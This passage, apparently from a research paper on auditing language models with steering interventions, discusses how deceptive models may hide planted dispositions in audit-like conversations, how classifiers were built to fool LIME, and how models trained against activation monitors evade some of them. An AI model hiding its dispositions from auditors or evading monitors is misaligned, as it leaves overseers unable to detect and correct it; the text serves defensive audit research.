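Auditors can judge a clean result by how often the same audit exposes dispositions planted in models, but that rate is realistic only if some of those models also hide the dispositions under steering. Both cases give some support for using several kinds of intervention. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and the trained Gemma model rarely reported vectors that pointed away from those in its training.

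To check for artefacts, Grant and colleagues also suggest testing whether steering activates units that are inactive on natural inputs. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell harmful from harmless divergence for every claim, but they think a large enough set of test cases is sufficient for many practical purposes.

Comparing a model's answers on altered copies of inputs with its answers on similar real inputs exposed the attack on LIME. This defence is harder to use in steering audits because a deceptive language model may hide its disposition in any conversation that resembles an audit, so the auditor may have no openly biased answers to compare against. Records of ordinary use could provide some if the disposition shows up often enough.

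Probes avoid the problem of detection, but models trained against activation monitors have learned to evade some of them.

More natural steering could reduce both detection and artefacts, but perhaps less so if the model has trained on such steering, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found with realistic copies. Weaker steering is simpler and should also reduce both. But it may expose fewer dispositions, so an auditor who lowers the strength has to measure the exposure rate again before relying on a clean result.
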